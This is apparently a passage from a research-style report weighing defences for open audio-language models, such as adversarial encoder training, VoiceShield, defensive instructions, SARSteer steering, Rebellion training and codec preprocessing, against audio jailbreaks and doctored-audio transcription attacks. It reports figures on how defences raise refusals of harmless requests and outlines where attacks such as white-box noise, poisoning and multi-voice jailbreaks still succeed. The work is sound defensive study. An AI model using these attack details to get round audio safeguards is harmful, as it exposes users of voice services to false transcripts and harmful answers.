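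Doctored audio would probably do little harm to overall accuracy. An attacker would have to place 400,000 hours of it in the dataset to affect even 1%, and the team may filter out bad transcripts. Attacks on a rare language or a particular name would need far less audio, but this is an inference, since neither Qwen report describes such an attack.

### Reasons to refuse

Adversarial training gives incomplete protection, especially to a model with public weights. Hardened recognisers still had a word error rate above 50% under white-box attack, and publishing the weights gives any attacker the access that such an attack requires. The developer would lose accuracy on ordinary recordings and still couldn't promise that the released model transcribes doctored audio reliably.

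Models built on the hardened encoder might be better protected, because their attackers would often have only the public version. But it's unclear how much protection would survive fine-tuning. Nafez and colleagues applied robust fine-tuning to a vulnerable public model, whereas here a developer would publish a robust model and users would fine-tune it in the ordinary way. If this removes most of the robustness, the argument that one encoder could protect many products fails.

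A robust encoder also does not stop a model from answering harmful requests that it encodes correctly. Feng and colleagues read 100 undisguised harmful requests to ten open models, which gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time. Developers concerned mainly with harmful answers therefore have good reason to improve refusals first.

The developer would publish the worse benchmark results, while most of the benefit would go to companies that later use the encoder in services exposed to attack. Those companies may not pay the developer or even tell it that they use the model. Developers therefore have only a weak incentive to harden an encoder, even if the total benefit exceeds the total loss.

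Compute is a weaker objection for a developer that applies adversarial training to a finished encoder. Checking the result would probably take more work than the training. The Qwen team reports results on emotion, music and environmental sound as well as transcription, and no one has measured how adversarial training affects these abilities in a model of this kind.

### Other defences against jailbreaks

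A developer can make an audio-language model refuse more harmful requests without changing its encoder. Feng and colleagues compared two such defences on the same ten models. One is VoiceShield, a separate classifier based on Whisper that blocks requests it flags as harmful. The other is a written instruction to the model to be careful. The first column of figures averages five kinds of attack, none of which uses optimised noise.

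| Defence | Harmful answers under attack | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 19.0% | 4.4% | 30.7% |
| Defensive instruction | 7.7% | 0.3% | 46.1% |

Both defences make the models refuse many more harmless requests, which is a serious drawback. VoiceShield is also unreliable against an attacker who can try many voices and languages. It cut harmful answers only from 45.8% to 44.1% in that case, compared with a cut from 17.6% to 0.4% when the jailbreak was spoken openly.

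Neither defence causes much delay. VoiceShield takes 0.14 seconds to check a request and can save time overall, because a blocked request doesn't reach the larger model. The defensive instruction also shortened responses, but partly because the models refused more often. The number of requests that all ten models answered fell from 23 of 200 without a defence to two with the instruction.

The refusal rates overstate the effect on everyday use if the harmless test requests resemble harmful ones. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired each harmful question with a similar harmless one, for example how to fake a bank statement with how to obtain an official one. One defensive instruction raised the share of harmless questions that Qwen2-Audio refused from 21.6% to 63.6%. On AirBench, a general audio benchmark, refusals rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. A developer who looks only at general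 benchmarks would therefore miss most of the unnecessary refusals.

Lin and colleagues' own method, SARSteer, changes the model's internal activations while it writes an answer. They first add a refusal such as "I cannot assist with that" to harmful spoken requests and measure the average change in activations, *v*. They then collect activations from harmless requests and find the ten directions in which these vary most. SARSteer removes the part of *v* that lies along those directions and adds a small multiple of the rest to each activation *h*:

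$$h' = h + \alpha\,(I - UU^{\top})\,v$$

The columns of *U* are the ten harmless directions, and α is 0.1. In a two-dimensional example, suppose *v* is (3, 4) and harmless requests vary only along the first axis. The method discards the 3 and adds 0.1 × (0, 4), which moves the model towards refusal without changing anything along the first axis.

On the paired questions, SARSteer cut harmful answers from 51.6% to 10.8% for Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 10.0% for Kimi-Audio. It also raised a balanced score, which averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones accepted, from 70% to 80% for Qwen2-Audio and from 61% to 89% for Kimi-Audio. Average AirBench scores, out of ten, rose from 7.43 to 7.53 for Qwen2-Audio and fell from 7.20 to 7.10 for Kimi-Audio.

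SARSteer looks much more attractive to a developer than robust encoder training, at least for jailbreaks. It needs 100 pairs of requests and no retraining, and adding a stored vector should take almost no time. But it leaves the encoder as vulnerable as before, so it can't prevent false transcripts. Lin and colleagues' main tests use fixed sets of requests, and an attacker with the weights could optimise noise against the steered model and might succeed considerably more often.

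Rebellion, the training method of Huang and colleagues, addresses optimised noise. It also cut the rate of harmful answers to reworded requests to zero, from 51% after ordinary reasoning training, which a robust encoder alone couldn't do. When the attacker could add four times as much noise, harmful answers rose to 33%, still far below the rate without Rebellion.

Rebellion takes fairly little compute, although Feng and colleagues regard training-based defences as too resource-intensive to scale easily. Ordinary reasoning training computes two gradients per update, one on safety examples and one on harmless ones. Rebellion computes a third to find the worst disturbance of the model's activations, so each update takes about 1.5 times as much computation. Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 safety examples and 2,000 others. A developer worried about jailbreaks would probably try Rebellion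 before hardening the encoder, though Rebellion's effect on transcription is unknown.

### Other defences of transcription

For transcription, the main alternatives change the audio before the recogniser receives it. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs*, used codecs, networks that compress sound into discrete codes and reconstruct it from them. The first codebook, a fixed list of possible codes, gives a rough version of the sound, and each further codebook adds some of the missing detail. With few codebooks, the codec discards fine detail and much of the perturbation with it.

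Too much compression also discards the speech. The codecs gave the lowest WER under attack with about four to eight codebooks. With very few codebooks, they caused errors on clean recordings, but clean WER levelled off at moderate settings. Prescott and colleagues don't say how much higher that level is than the WER without a codec, so a developer can't directly compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from adversarial training.

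The table gives WER on English audiobooks under two white-box attacks. Only the second takes the codec into account, and it is allowed to change each audio sample by twice as much as the first.

| Processing | Whisper-base, codec ignored | Whisper-base, codec considered | wav2vec 2.0, codec ignored | wav2vec 2.0, codec considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | – | 23.2% | – |
| MP3 | 29.5% | 107.5% | 23.3% | 30.1% |
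| EnCodec | 39.0% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 18.8% |
| DAC | 26.9% | 16.1% | 10.8% | 14.2% |
| Mimi | 32.1% | 23.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% |

DAC has the best results overall, and it doesn't require retraining the recogniser. But the second attack was probably too weak to show how well the codecs work. It was designed with knowledge of the codec and had twice the budget, so it should have done at least as much damage as the first, yet Whisper made fewer errors under it with all three neural codecs. A codec's output jumps from one code to another, so it has no useful gradient, and the attack used a crude substitute. A better substitute could raise these error rates considerably.

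The result for wav2vec 2.0 without a codec also suggests that the attack was weak. The model's WER reached only 23%, even though the budget allows a perturbation of roughly 14 dB for speech at a typical level. Shah and colleagues' attack raised the base model's WER by an average of 54 points.

A codec also adds delay and compute to the processing of every recording. For a service that handles millions of hours of audio, one-time adversarial training could easily take less compute overall.

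Randomised smoothing, the random-noise defence that Olivier and Raj tried on Whisper-base in 2022, is simpler than adversarial training but raised clean WER on LibriSpeech to 9.6%. Increasing the standard deviation of the noise from 0.02 to 0.03 raised clean WER further, to 18.9%, and raised WER under a 40 dB attack from 21.4% to 27.8%.

Developers competing on transcription accuracy probably wouldn't accept such losses from smoothing on every recording, since adversarial training adds far fewer errors to clean speech. But smoothing doesn't change the recogniser's weights, so it is still useful when a service can apply it only to recordings it already suspects.

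### A separate robust version

A developer could release an adversarially trained version separately, offering robustness without lowering the main model's benchmark results. The Qwen team already publishes three downloadable versions of Qwen3-Omni: one that answers directly, one that reasons first, and one that writes detailed descriptions of audio. It made the third because researchers lacked a general audio-captioning model. An adversarially trained version would fit this practice, although nothing the team has published indicates that it plans one.

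A developer could release only the adversarially trained encoder, trained with a feature-matching loss so that the existing language model can still use its output. Users could then run the same language model with either this encoder or the original, and the developer could publish results for both.

Users who would suffer badly from a false transcript have the strongest reason to choose the hardened encoder. Nafez and colleagues mention voice controls in cars and large transcription services. Suppose that robust training adds *c* errors per 100 words on clean recordings and removes *b* on attacked ones, and that an error caused by an attacker does *k* times as much harm as an ordinary error. Robust training then reduces total harm if the share of attacked recordings is greater than

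$$\frac{c}{c + k\,b}$$

For standard adversarial fine-tuning in the multilingual tests, where *c* is 3.9 and *b* is 49.8, the threshold is about 7% of recordings if all errors are equally harmful. If an error caused by an attacker is 100 times as harmful as any other, the threshold falls to about one recording in 1,300, or about one in 2,600 for TransferBreaker. These thresholds apply to perturbations computed on the public model and would be higher for an attacker with better information.

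Such a user may be better off hardening a private copy than waiting for a public one. An attacker would then lack the final weights and have to work from an imitation of them, and attacks of that kind did less damage in the multilingual tests than white-box attacks. Because robust training protects a private model better than a public one, developers of open models have a fair argument for publishing the training code and leaving the hardening to the users who need it.
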